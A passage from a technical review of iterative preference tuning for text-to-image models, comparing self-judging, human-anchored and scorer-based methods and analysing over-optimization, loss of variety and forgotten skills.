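The most detailed record of the effects of additional feedback rounds comes from a language model. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) train small models to write floor plans for apartment buildings as structured text. For each building outline, the model produced four plans, and one of ten practising architects rated them, ranked them and corrected the best one. The researchers updated the model between rounds, so the architects judged better plans in later rounds. In total, the researchers collected about 10,000 corrected plans and 90,000 comparisons.

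Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues measured the value of additional feedback by retraining the model on the first 1,500 examples, then on the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000. Performance generally improved, and they conclude that returns diminish as the dataset grows, but the evidence for this is mixed. Performance levelled off early on buildings created by a program. On real building outlines, the largest gains came at 3,000 examples and at 9,000, the last point they tested, so the architects may have stopped while more feedback would still have helped.

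The test also can't separate the effect of the amount of feedback from the effect of its quality. The later examples came from a better model, and comparing four good plans provides different information from comparing four bad ones. Collecting 9,000 judgments on the first model's output therefore wouldn't necessarily produce the same curve.

Unlike the image studies, this one tested what happened outside the area of the feedback. The table shows how often the first plan from the 0.6-billion-parameter model passed all the automatic checks, for example that rooms don't overlap and that the plan includes corridors.

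| Stage | Program-made buildings | Real building outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 90.2% | 23.8% |
| After training on the architects' corrected plans | 48.7% | 37.4% |
| After reinforcement learning with the checks alone | 97.3% | 74.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with the checks and a scorer trained on the architects' rankings | 96.8% | 79.3% |

Training on the corrected plans helped with real outlines but nearly halved the success rate on the buildings the model originally learned from. Both versions of reinforcement learning started from this weakened model and reversed the drop. The version without the architects' scorer did so just as well, so the automatic checks account for most of the recovery. These checks were also part of the training reward, which makes high pass rates less surprising. A program can check floor plans against exact rules, but there is no such test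 for most losses in an image generator, such as a missing style or a narrower range of poses.

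## Experiments in which people judge only at the start

A developer who can't afford human judges in every round can collect their choices once, before the first round, and reuse them. A method called SAIL uses those choices to teach the model people's taste, then has the model judge its own images. An older method, SPIN-Diffusion, uses the images people picked as the winners in every round and the model's own images as the losers. Both methods generate new images in later rounds without collecting any new information about what people like.

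### A model that ranks its own images

*SAIL*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, starts from 50,000 human comparisons, about 6% of Pick-a-Pic. The researchers tune a generator on them with DPO, and the tuned model then goes through several rounds:

1. Take 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts.
2. Generate eight candidates for each prompt.
3. Let the model score the candidates.
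4. Keep the best and the worst candidate for each prompt as a winner and a loser.
5. Mix these pairs with some of the original human pairs and train on the mixture with DPO. The latest model is both the starting point and the reference.

The score is DPO's implicit reward, up to a constant factor. For judging, the reference is the original model, from before any preference training:

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{original}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{current}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\big]$$

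The program estimates this average from ten random combinations of noise and noise level. Three invented candidates show how the ranking works.

| Candidate | Original model's error | Current model's error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street under a plain sky | 0.060 | 0.059 | +0.001 |
| Detailed street | 0.120 | 0.116 | +0.004 |
| Blurred street | 0.090 | 0.092 | −0.002 |

The detailed street wins and the blurred one loses. The picture with the plain sky has the lowest error only because plain areas are easy to denoise. Subtracting the original model's error removes most of this advantage and leaves the change in error from training on people's choices.

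The judge needs only 20 network predictions to score an image, while drawing the image takes about 100 (50 steps, each with and without the prompt). However, the method still replaces human work with a good deal of computing, since three rounds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 50,000 prompts and 400,000 new images.

### Three rounds from 50,000 comparisons

The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts, with PickScore and HPSv2 multiplied by 100.

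| Model | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | −0.013 | 20.62 | 26.21 | 5.38 |
| DPO on 50,000 human pairs | 0.072 | 20.80 | 26.38 | 5.42 |
| SAIL, round 1 | 0.114 | 20.89 | 26.49 | 5.46 |
| SAIL, round 2 | 0.173 | 20.95 | 26.65 | 5.47 |
| SAIL, round 3 | 0.233 | 21.00 | 26.75 | 5.49 |
| DPO on about 850,000 human pairs | 0.206 | 21.07 | 26.57 | 5.48 |

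After three rounds, SAIL scored higher than DPO trained on the full dataset on every measure except PickScore. PickScore was trained on the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, the same population that supplied the human pairs, so it is the scorer closest to their taste. On it, DPO still had a small advantage with 17 times as much human data. The pattern was the same for SDXL after two rounds, where SAIL had an ImageReward of 0.984 against 0.934 for full DPO and a PickScore of 22.51 against 22.59.

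These comparisons use only automatic scorers, so they don't establish that people would prefer SAIL's images. The scores also moved in different directions in the last round on PartiPrompts, a list of 1,632 prompts of varying difficulty. ImageReward fell from 0.320 to 0.307 and PickScore from 21.62 to 21.61, while HPSv2 and the aesthetic score rose. The PickScore change is negligible, because *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* reports that scores on the same list vary by 0.01 to 0.02 between random seeds. It gives no such range for ImageReward, so that drop could be chance or the start of a decline.

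Self-judging can also improve a model already tuned on a large human dataset. The researchers ran two more rounds on the model tuned on all the Pick-a-Pic pairs, using prompts from JourneyDB. ImageReward rose from 0.206 to 0.430 and PickScore from 21.07 to 21.27. Two rounds starting from the small dataset had raised ImageReward by 0.10, less than half as much. A model trained on more human choices is probably a better judge, although the different prompts may also have helped.

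It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the model's judgments. Each round also trains on human pairs again and moves the reference to the latest model, which lets the weights move further. *SAIL* doesn't include a run that repeats this schedule with human pairs alone in its main comparisons. In the closest test, the researchers built pairs from two random candidates instead of the best and the worst. After the first round, ImageReward was 0.106 instead of 0.114, and HPSv2 was 26.40 instead of 26.49. It isn't clear from the description whether the model still picked the winner of each pair. If it didn't, most of the ImageReward gain in that round had little to do with its judgments.

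### One round without human pairs

The researchers also left the human pairs out of the second round.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Round 2 with human pairs | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
| Round 2 without human pairs | 20.86 | 0.156 | 26.55 |

They describe the result as a significant drop in performance. The model without human pairs scored lower than the one with them on all three measures, but only its PickScore fell from the previous round, by 0.03. With 500 prompts, chance alone could easily produce a change of that size. The rise in ImageReward shows that the model's own pairs can be useful for at least one round.

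The researchers' description of the images is more worrying than the scores. Different starting noises began to produce similar pictures, and the model's confidence in its preferences often rose above 90%. They also report that the model became less accurate as a judge. They attribute the similar pictures to overfitting on pairs the model was already confident about, and the weaker judgment to forgetting what it had learned from the human pairs. The main text gives no figures for variety or for the model's accuracy as a judge, so it is unclear how large either loss was. The average scores in the table would not show a loss of variety.

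### How self-judging amplifies a preference

A short calculation shows why a model that judges itself can become overconfident. Let $p_0$ be the original model and $p_i$ the current one. Suppose that the current model labels pairs with the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by its own reward, $\beta\log(p_i/p_0)$, and that DPO then fits those labels perfectly, with $p_i$ as the reference. The next model is

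$$p_{i+1}(x) \propto p_i(x)\,\frac{p_i(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Each round of self-judging applies the current model's differences from the original a second time. If DPO on the human pairs produced $p_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, the first round of self-judging gives $p_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$ and the second gives $p_0\,e^{4r/\beta}$. The exponent doubles each round, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$. When a fixed judge makes fresh choices from large pools, the exponent instead grows by equal steps.

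Suppose the original model produces equal numbers of photographs and drawings, and human choices raise the share of photographs to 75%. Self-judging raises it to 90% in the first round and 98.8% in the second, although nobody has expressed a stronger preference for photographs. SAIL's labels are even more extreme than those in this example, because the higher-scoring candidate always wins. Short training runs and the human pairs slow the shift.

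Mistakes grow in the same way. For example, imperfect training might leave the model with a slight preference for oversaturated colours that the human pairs do not show. If half of the original images were oversaturated and the reward gap is only 0.1, the share rises to 52.5% after the first tuning. Three rounds of self-judging then raise it to 55%, 60% and 69%. The model favours the saturated images because of its earlier mistake, whereas a person judging the new images would have no reason to favour them.

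Replaying the human pairs slows this growth. If they show no preference about colour and cover the same mixture of images as the generated pairs, the saturated share after three rounds reaches 63% instead of 69% when they make up a quarter of the training pairs, and only 55% when they make up three quarters. SAIL gives its mix ratio as 0.25. In its printed formula this is the share of generated pairs, but the description of the settings could also mean the share of human pairs. Which reading is correct affects both how much protection the replay offers and how much of the results can be attributed to self-judging.

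Replay can't correct errors in the human comparisons. If the 50,000 comparisons happen to favour saturated colours, every round trains the model towards those colours again. Replay also can't correct new tendencies in the model's outputs that don't appear in the old images.

### Checking a judge on pairs it has already seen

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* uses pairs labelled by people to estimate and correct the errors of a cheap judge. The method, DeDPO, trains once on stored pairs, not in rounds, but it addresses the same problem of learning from a small amount of human data. The main experiments used 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, of which 1,250 kept their human labels. Another judge labelled the remaining 3,750. This was usually Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can interpret images and text.

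Simply adding the machine labels to the human ones pulls the generator towards the machine's taste. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, gave less weight than people did to photographic realism. More machine labels don't average this out, because the errors point in the same direction. DeDPO therefore labels all the pairs by machine, including those that already have human labels, and uses the loss

$$\text{average over all pairs of } \ell(\text{machine}) \;+\; \text{average over human pairs of } \big[\ell(\text{human}) - \ell(\text{machine})\big]$$

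Here $\ell$ is the DPO loss computed with the label in parentheses. The second average estimates how much the machine's mistakes distort the first and corrects for it. If people label a random quarter of the pairs, each disagreement between person and machine counts four times in the correction, because it stands for itself and three similar pairs that nobody checked. The researchers prove that the corrected loss equals the all-human loss on average, however inaccurate the machine's labels are. Their guarantee about the trained model also requires that the machine was not trained on the labels used to check it.

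A self-judging model breaks this condition because it has already trained on the human pairs. Its judgments on those pairs tend to match the human ones, so the correction is close to zero even if the model judges other pairs badly. The researchers call this double-dipping. Their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 show the effect. Training on the 1,250 human pairs alone gave a PickScore of 21.76.

| Judge for the other 3,750 pairs | Without correction | With correction |
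|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 21.79 | 21.84 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| People | 21.88 | – |

The model's own labels added only 0.03 to the gain from the human pairs, and the correction added another 0.05. For Qwen2.5-VL, the correction added 0.20. Yet by the end of training, the model's labels matched the human ones on 95% of pairs, compared with 83% for Qwen2.5-VL. Agreement was this high partly because the researchers had used PickScore to filter out ambiguous pairs. In a retraining loop, a model has to rank several of its own images for the same prompt, which is much harder.

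About 20 people also compared the tuned models' images without knowing which model had made them, judging around 800 pairs in each comparison. Leaving out ties, they preferred images from corrected training to those from uncorrected training 54.1% of the time overall and 57.3% of the time for visual quality. They preferred images from training on all 5,000 human labels to those from the corrected version 54.0% of the time. The corrected models in this test used labels from Qwen2.5-VL, so the result supports combining a small human dataset with an outside judge but provides little evidence about self-judging.

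Adding machine-labelled pairs to a fixed set of human labels helps only up to a point. With 1,250 human-labelled pairs, uncorrected training did best with 8,800 machine-labelled pairs and then got worse. The corrected version kept improving slightly up to 38,800 and declined less at 98,800. The added pairs were of lower quality, and DPO on human labels alone also got worse when the researchers added more human-labelled pairs, so these numbers are not general limits.

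### Judging by denoising error alone

A model can also score its own images without any human choices. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) add noise to a finished image and measure how accurately the model predicts that noise. Their method, SOLACE, gives higher rewards for lower errors and trains the model with GRPO, comparing 16 images for each prompt. The idea is that a model pretrained on real, captioned pictures should predict the noise more accurately when an image is realistic and matches its prompt.

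On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised the score on a test of object counts, colours and positions from 0.65 to 0.71, and the score for rendering text from 0.61 to 0.67. PickScore rose only from 22.34 to 22.41, and Kim and Cho acknowledge that the reward doesn't align strongly with human preference. Still, in a user study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people preferred the tuned model to the original for both realism and match to the prompt.

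Unlike SAIL's score, this reward does not subtract an earlier model's error, so in the invented example above it would rank the street under a plain sky first. Training can exploit this weakness. Kim and Cho got blank or textureless images, whose added noise is very easy to predict, when they trained on too many of the denoising steps or generated the candidates without classifier-free guidance.

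The supplement to *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* reports that a rapid, sustained rise in the model's reward preceded the degenerate images, so a sudden jump in a self-judging model's reward is a warning sign. A KL penalty alone didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers avoided it by training only on the last 60% of the steps and keeping guidance on while generating candidates. Variety did not fall with those settings. The average CLIP distance between 64 images for the same prompt was 0.952 before training and 0.955 after.

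Kim and Cho compared a frozen judge with one that changes along with the generator. The frozen judge did not cause severe over-optimization, but the text-rendering score stayed at 0.61, while the changing judge raised it to 0.67. SAIL falls between the two, because the reference in its score is fixed but the judging model changes every round.

### Human-picked images against the model's own

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted SPIN-Diffusion from a method for language models in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*. They used the winning images in Pick-a-Pic and ignored the losing ones. In every round, the latest model generates a new image for each prompt. The human-picked image counts as the winner and the new image as the loser, so the model never has to choose among its own images.

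With the previous round's model as the reference, let $\Delta^w$ be the difference in denoising error from the DPO loss for the human-picked image, and $\Delta^g$ the same difference for the generated one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(-B\,(\Delta^w - \Delta^g)\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a convex, decreasing function and $B$ is a positive multiplier. If $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, this is the diffusion version of the DPO loss.

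Yuan and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 in three rounds. For each of 500 test prompts, they generated five images and kept the one with the best average score, which is why the numbers are higher than in SAIL's results.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 21.20 | 0.816 | 5.77 |
| Plain training on the winners | 21.45 | 1.105 | 5.95 |
| DPO on winners and losers | 21.89 | 1.050 | 5.89 |
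| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 1.013 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 1.109 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 1.124 | 6.25 |

The second round overtook DPO on all three measures without using the losing images in the dataset. The third round added little, but the researchers had reduced the learning rate by a factor of 400, so the small gain doesn't show that the method had reached its limit.

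SPIN-Diffusion's advantage over DPO was mainly in aesthetic score. After the third round, its image had the higher aesthetic score on 86.8% of prompts, but the higher PickScore on only 62.4% and the higher ImageReward on 55.8%. In a sample of Pick-a-Pic that Yuan and colleagues checked, the aesthetic predictor matched people's choices only 52% of the time, compared with 74% for PickScore, which was trained on that dataset. On a larger set of 3,200 prompts, SPIN-Diffusion and DPO had almost the same PickScore, 22.34 and 22.30, and DPO's ImageReward was slightly higher.

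One experiment isolates the benefit of a new round by continuing to train the first-round model in two ways. In one run, the losing images and the reference model still came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the PickScore and HPSv2 results got worse. In the other, both came from the newer model, and the scores improved. Updating both together clearly helped, though the experiment doesn't show whether the new images or the new reference mattered more.

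### Why SPIN-Diffusion stops improving

SPIN-Diffusion has a natural end point, which SAIL lacks. Suppose the model's images have exactly the same distribution as the human-picked ones. Whatever the new weights are, the average of $\Delta^w$ then equals the average of $\Delta^g$. Because $\ell$ is convex,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(-B(\Delta^w-\Delta^g)\big)\big] \;\ge\; \ell\big(-B\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^w-\Delta^g]\big) = \ell(0)$$

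Leaving the weights unchanged gives a loss of exactly $\ell(0)$, so no update can do better. Yuan and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable choice of multipliers, SPIN-Diffusion does not stop while ordinary training on the human-picked images could still improve the model.

In the example with photographs, suppose 75% of the human-picked images are photographs and the model starts at 50%. With perfect training and a penalty $\beta$ of 2, each round halves the remaining gap in log-odds. The share of photographs rises to 63%, then 70%, then 72%, and approaches 75%. In the earlier self-judging example, the share passed 75% and kept rising towards 100%.

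This end point protects the model from runaway preferences, but it also limits the model to the quality of the images that people picked at the start. Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably improves partly by imitating the better generators that made Pick-a-Pic's images. A stronger model such as SDXL would have less to gain, since SPIN-Diffusion would steer it towards images that lowered its PickScore in plain training.

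The labels also become less reliable as the model improves. SPIN-Diffusion always treats the generated image as the loser, even when a person would prefer it. This is usually a reasonable guess early in training, but once the model's images are about as good as the ones people picked, many of the labels are wrong, and training pushes the model away from some of its best images.

### Raising the quality of the winners

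Later methods take the winners from other sources. *RealDPO* (2025) uses real data and updates the reference model during training. Real data can let a model exceed the quality of older generators, but it helps only if it shows what people want. A user who asks for a fantasy illustration, for example, may not prefer an image that resembles a photograph.

*Improvement-Guided Iterative DPO for Diffusion Models* creates new winners as the generator changes. It trains a separate improvement model on existing human preference pairs to learn what distinguishes preferred images from rejected ones. In each round, the generator's latest image is the loser, and the improvement model produces a better version of it, which becomes the winner. The paper reports better alignment with preferences and more variety than other tuning methods, without further human labels. The winners' quality no longer has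 a fixed limit, but it depends on whether the improvement model still works on images unlike those in its training pairs. If the model has learned to add contrast or gloss, it can add more in every round.

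## Experiments with automatic scorers as judges

A developer who can't pay people to judge every new image can use an automatic scorer such as PickScore. In *SPROUT*, Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) timed a training loop with an automatic scorer on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In each round, the model made 24 images for each of eight prompts, a check based on an object detector compared the images with their prompts, and the program updated the weights. A round took about 607 seconds on one older graphics processor. Generating and scoring the 192 images took 56% of that time, a little under two seconds per image. The whole run, including training, took about 17 hours. A person spending five seconds per image would need about 27 hours just to judge the run's 19,200 images.

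SPROUT reduces computation further by choosing prompts before generating any images. If all 24 images for a prompt get the same mark, the model can learn almost nothing from them. A small program predicts from each prompt's text how large an update it will cause, and favours prompts with large predicted updates. With this selection, the model needed about 44% as many rounds to reach the final score achieved with random selection. The advantage was not statistically clear with larger batches or longer runs.

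A fixed scorer also makes different mistakes from people. It overrates the same kind of image in every round, whereas a person may notice a new kind of fault the first time it appears. Unlike the judge in SAIL, the scorer doesn't change with the generator, and the images may gradually become unlike any it was trained on.

### RSIDiff: filtering a model's own images

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with their RSIDiff method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the fully automatic loop described at the start, tests what scorers add to plain self-training. When they tuned the model on its own unfiltered images, artifacts built up from round to round. Pictures of a dog lost their fine detail until only a rough outline remained, and the images as a whole drifted away from the original model's. They blame a shortage of images that people would want and a build-up of errors, such as a dog with five legs.

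RSIDiff has three remedies. One is better prompts, which matter twice because each prompt also serves as the image's caption in training. The language model Llama 3 removed unclear and unspecific prompts, and a clustering program picked a varied set from the rest. Another remedy is the filter, which chose each round's 300 training images using CLIP's measure of how well image and text match, an aesthetic score and HPSv2. The last remedy gives unusual images less influence. If $d$ is an image's average distance from the original model's images, its weight in training is

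$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le 35\\ e^{-(d-35)/2} & \text{if } d > 35 \end{cases}$$

An image at a distance of 37 gets 37% of its normal weight, and one at 41 gets 5%. The program always measures distance from the original model, so this weighting works a little like a fixed reference model.

The scores peaked in the sixth of eight rounds and then declined. At the peak, HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, was 7.0% above its starting value, and ImageReward was 181.6% above. The ImageReward percentage means little because the score can be zero or negative and its starting value was probably small. The human evidence is more useful. Eight people gave 4,800 answers in total and preferred the sixth-round model to the original 69.0% of the time for visual appeal and 77.2% of the time for faithfulness to the prompt.

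They also preferred RSIDiff to a model tuned once on 5,000 unfiltered images from the same improved prompts, by 59.8% and 64.9%. Some of the difference could come from overtraining in the other model. It went through its images 500 times, for a total of 2.5 million training examples, while six rounds of RSIDiff used 54,000.

Removing any one of the remedies noticeably lowered the scores. For the test without better prompts, the researchers used simple ones made up of "a photo of" and the name of an object. Without any of the remedies, the model ended up worse than it had started. When filtering, keeping 300 images per round worked much better than keeping 100. Keeping 1,000 or 2,000 gave better results in the early rounds, but progress slowed after the third round and PickScore fell, probably because more faulty images passed the filter.

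The experiment doesn't show how variety changed. The filter compared images made for different prompts, so subjects that the model draws well had an advantage over difficult ones. The prompts were also less varied in style than the clustering suggests, since eight of the nine published examples mention ArtStation, a website for digital artists. The weighting can't distinguish an original picture from a defective one if both are far from the usual output.

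The researchers also ran three rounds on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. The scorers first selected from 13,000 images, and people then narrowed that selection to 1,000 by hand. The published examples show better hands and more plausible scenes, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the manual step.

### Why training finds a scorer's mistakes

Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an independent error. The images with the highest scores tend to be good, but the scorer also tends to overrate them. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 among the candidates, the error accounts for 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the top images' lead in score over the average. After some rounds, most of the bad candidates are gone and quality varies less. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.25 while that of the error stays at 0.5,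 the error accounts for 80% of the lead.

At that point selection is mostly wasted, but the images don't necessarily get worse. That happens when a feature that raises the score also harms the image. Strong colours, for example, may improve a dull image but ruin one that is already colourful, so over-optimization can follow real improvement.

Early work on diffusion models relied on people to notice the decline. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured it by training on one scorer and testing with another. If the training score keeps rising while the other score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting something specific to the first scorer. In the paper's tests with Stable Diffusion 1.4, making 100 weight updates per batch of images instead of two raised DDPO's training score faster but worsened over-optimization.

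A second scorer can reveal only the errors that it doesn't share with the first. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found that several scorers share a large weakness in detecting visible defects. They collected 202 pairs of images in which one had such defects, for example a bent tennis racket or an extra limb, and the other did not. With ties counted as half, ImageReward scored the clean image higher 68% of the time, HPS (a scorer from the HPSv2 family) 53% and the LAION aesthetic predictor 42%. The object detector Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the pairs. Training a generator on any of these scores would therefore do little to discourage such defects.

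Hong and colleagues then trained Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece rather than by diffusion. Training on HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures, and training on the object detector led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Distorted objects appeared with every scorer.

The effect of training on HPS differed with the size of the generator. GPT-4o rated the images for realism from 0 to 1, and the smaller version's score rose from 0.36 to 0.45, while the larger version's fell from 0.55 to 0.47. This fits the calculation above, because a weak generator has more real faults that a rough scorer can help to remove, but two models are too few to establish the pattern.

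### The same training with and without a KL penalty

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) applies GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise to the finished image. Flow-GRPO adds random noise at each step so that the model can try different paths. It also trains on rough images made in 10 steps instead of 40, which makes training over four times as fast.

The researchers trained separate models for three tasks. One reward checked the number, colour and position of objects, another checked the spelling of text in the image, and the third was PickScore. They then measured image quality on a different set of prompts. DeQA in the table scores general image quality.

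| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | – | Objects 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
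| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

Without the penalty, the model learned to arrange objects correctly, but its pictures became much worse. With the penalty, it learned the task equally well and kept nearly all of its image quality, though training took longer. The model had also learned the skill itself, not just how to exploit the checker, because a model trained on scenes with two to four objects drew scenes with five or six correctly 48% of the time, compared with 13% before training.

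In the PickScore run without a penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noises produced nearly identical pictures. Every measure of quality in the table improved, but the table's measures all rate one image at a time, so they can't show this problem. The KL penalty prevented the loss of variety and lowered PickScore by only 0.10.

### Narrowing without scoring errors

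A generator can lose variety even if its scorer is always right. If one style is slightly better than the others, it eventually takes over, as theory predicts for a fixed preference. Correcting the scorer's errors doesn't prevent this, because each picture's score is already correct.

In that theory, images with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. Reinforcement learning can change them. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes a rich-get-richer effect in which more frequent outcomes receive a stronger training signal. Suppose 20% of a model's images are watercolours and 10% are woodcuts, both with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.3. In a simple model with one adjustable number for each kind of image, the gradient for that number is the kind's share of the images times the difference between its reward and the average. The gradient is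 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for watercolours and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for woodcuts. Watercolours therefore become more common relative to woodcuts, although the scorer rates the two equally.

Lost variety in language models is usually detected by measuring the entropy, or randomness, of the model's choices, which tends to fall as the outputs become more alike. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check fails in image generators like those tuned by Flow-GRPO, where the entropy of each denoising step stays constant while variety collapses. The sampling schedule fixes how much noise is added at each step, and training changes only where the network steers the picture. The network can therefore learn to steer all the noisy pictures towards the same result without lowering the entropy. Tan and colleagues instead measure how much the images differ in features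 related to human perception, and add this to the reward.

A more direct test is to generate several images for the same prompt and compare them. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) averages the distance between pairs of images, using two measures of visual difference, LPIPS and DreamSim. It reports this average separately from whether the images still match their prompts, because a model can fail in either way.

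### Abilities that the reward leaves out

Training can also damage a skill that the scorer doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tuned models for beauty using 45 animal names as prompts, then asked for a green rabbit, four wolves in a park and a dog on the moon. Models tuned with DDPO and another existing method followed these prompts less well than models tuned with the researchers' own method, even though the images had similar aesthetic scores. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the failures were.

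The broader tests found smaller losses. After Flow-GRPO trained its model on object counts, colours and positions, scores on a wider test improved in six of seven categories, but texture fell from 0.734 to 0.724. In the SPROUT experiment, the overall score for following prompts rose from 0.43 to 0.48, while counting fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward there included counting, so even a rewarded skill can decline if others improve enough to raise the average. Both drops are small and could be due to chance.

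A model can exploit the scorer's errors, produce less varied outputs or forget what it learned earlier while its training score rises. This makes the three problems easy to confuse, but each shows up in a different test.

| Problem | One image, judged by people | Many images for one prompt | Prompts that need other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator exploits the scorer's errors | Worse than its score suggests | May still vary | May be unaffected |
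| The output narrows | Good | Look alike | May be unaffected |
| The generator forgets a skill | Good on the trained task | May still vary | Worse than before training |

A model can have all of these problems at once. For example, one that produces the same oversaturated portrait for every prompt exploits the scorer, lacks variety and no longer follows instructions.

### Penalties, extra scorers and early stopping

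A KL penalty helps against all three problems because it limits every kind of change, good or bad, so its strength is a compromise. According to *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a very strong penalty prevents the model from learning the task, while no penalty lets it converge on the single image with the highest reward. Even with a well-chosen penalty, Flow-GRPO occasionally exploited the reward on certain prompts. In the 2024 tests, a KL penalty reduced over-optimization less than the researchers' proposed method, which rewards each denoising step separately and periodically resets parts of the network that estimates those rewards.

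The standard penalty is also weakest where variety is most at risk. For each denoising step, it is

$$\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2s^2}$$

where the two $\mu$ are the averages that the current and reference models predict for the next picture, and $s$ is the spread of the added noise. Doubling the spread cuts the penalty for the same change to a quarter. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, point out that the spread is largest in the early steps, which decide the composition. They found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the variety among images. Their version of the penalty is strong in the early steps and absent in the late ones.

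DiverseGRPO also groups the images for each prompt by similarity and gives smaller groups a larger bonus. With N images in total and n in a group, the bonus is $\sqrt{N/n}$ times a constant. If 12 of 16 images are close-up portraits and 4 show the whole person, the portraits get 1.15 times the constant and the others get 2 times the constant. Together, the two changes increased variety by 13% to 18% at the same quality scores. But a group can also be small because its images are defective, so the bonus still depends on a scorer that can recognise defects.

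Combining scorers helps if they make different mistakes. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro on both HPS and the object detector, realism rose to 0.57, compared with 0.47 for HPS alone and 0.52 for the detector alone. Distorted objects remained, since neither scorer reliably detected them. The researchers therefore built a scorer for defects, using about 200 example images to refine the question they put to Qwen2.5-VL. This scorer picked the clean image in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism to 0.66 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.65 to 0.58. These ratings also came from GPT-4o, so people might disagree with them.

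Early stopping takes little effort, but the developer needs to know when to stop. RSIDiff was best after six rounds, which the researchers learned only by running eight and testing each version. Zhang and colleagues also object that early stopping relies on someone inspecting the images, which is hard on a large scale. And a loop can lose variety while its pictures are still getting better, so stopping when quality peaks may be too late to preserve variety.

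### Written critiques and edited images

A score shows which image is better but not why. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, use written criticism to create more informative pairs. Their method, RPO, has five steps:

1. A model called LLaVA-Critic describes how an image fails to match its prompt.
2. Qwen2.5-VL turns the criticism into a few short editing instructions.
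3. An image editor based on ControlNet carries them out while keeping most of the picture unchanged.
4. An automatic scorer decides whether the original or the edited image is the winner.
5. The generator trains on these pairs with DPO.

The scorer is still necessary because many edits fail. ImageReward scored only about 60% of the edited images higher than the originals. Pairs with failed edits are still useful, since the edited image can serve as the loser.

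Zhao and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion 1.5 models already tuned on human comparisons from Pick-a-Pic.

| Training data | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human pairs | 20.66 | 0.278 | 0.2650 |
| 200,000 human pairs | 20.74 | 0.364 | 0.2657 |
| 100,000 human pairs and 100,000 RPO pairs | 20.75 | 0.440 | 0.2663 |

By these scorers' ratings, the artificial pairs were at least as useful as the same number of additional human pairs. The benefit was much smaller for SDXL, where ImageReward rose from 0.918 to 0.935 and PickScore fell from 21.92 to 21.89.

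RPO doesn't remove the risk of over-optimization. The criticism improves the candidates, but an automatic scorer still picks the winners, and the results include no human ratings. The researchers trained only once on a fixed set of pairs. They suggest using the method in a loop but have not tested it, so it is unclear whether the editor would keep correcting faults after many rounds or start to introduce new ones.

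### Refreshing the scorer with new judgments

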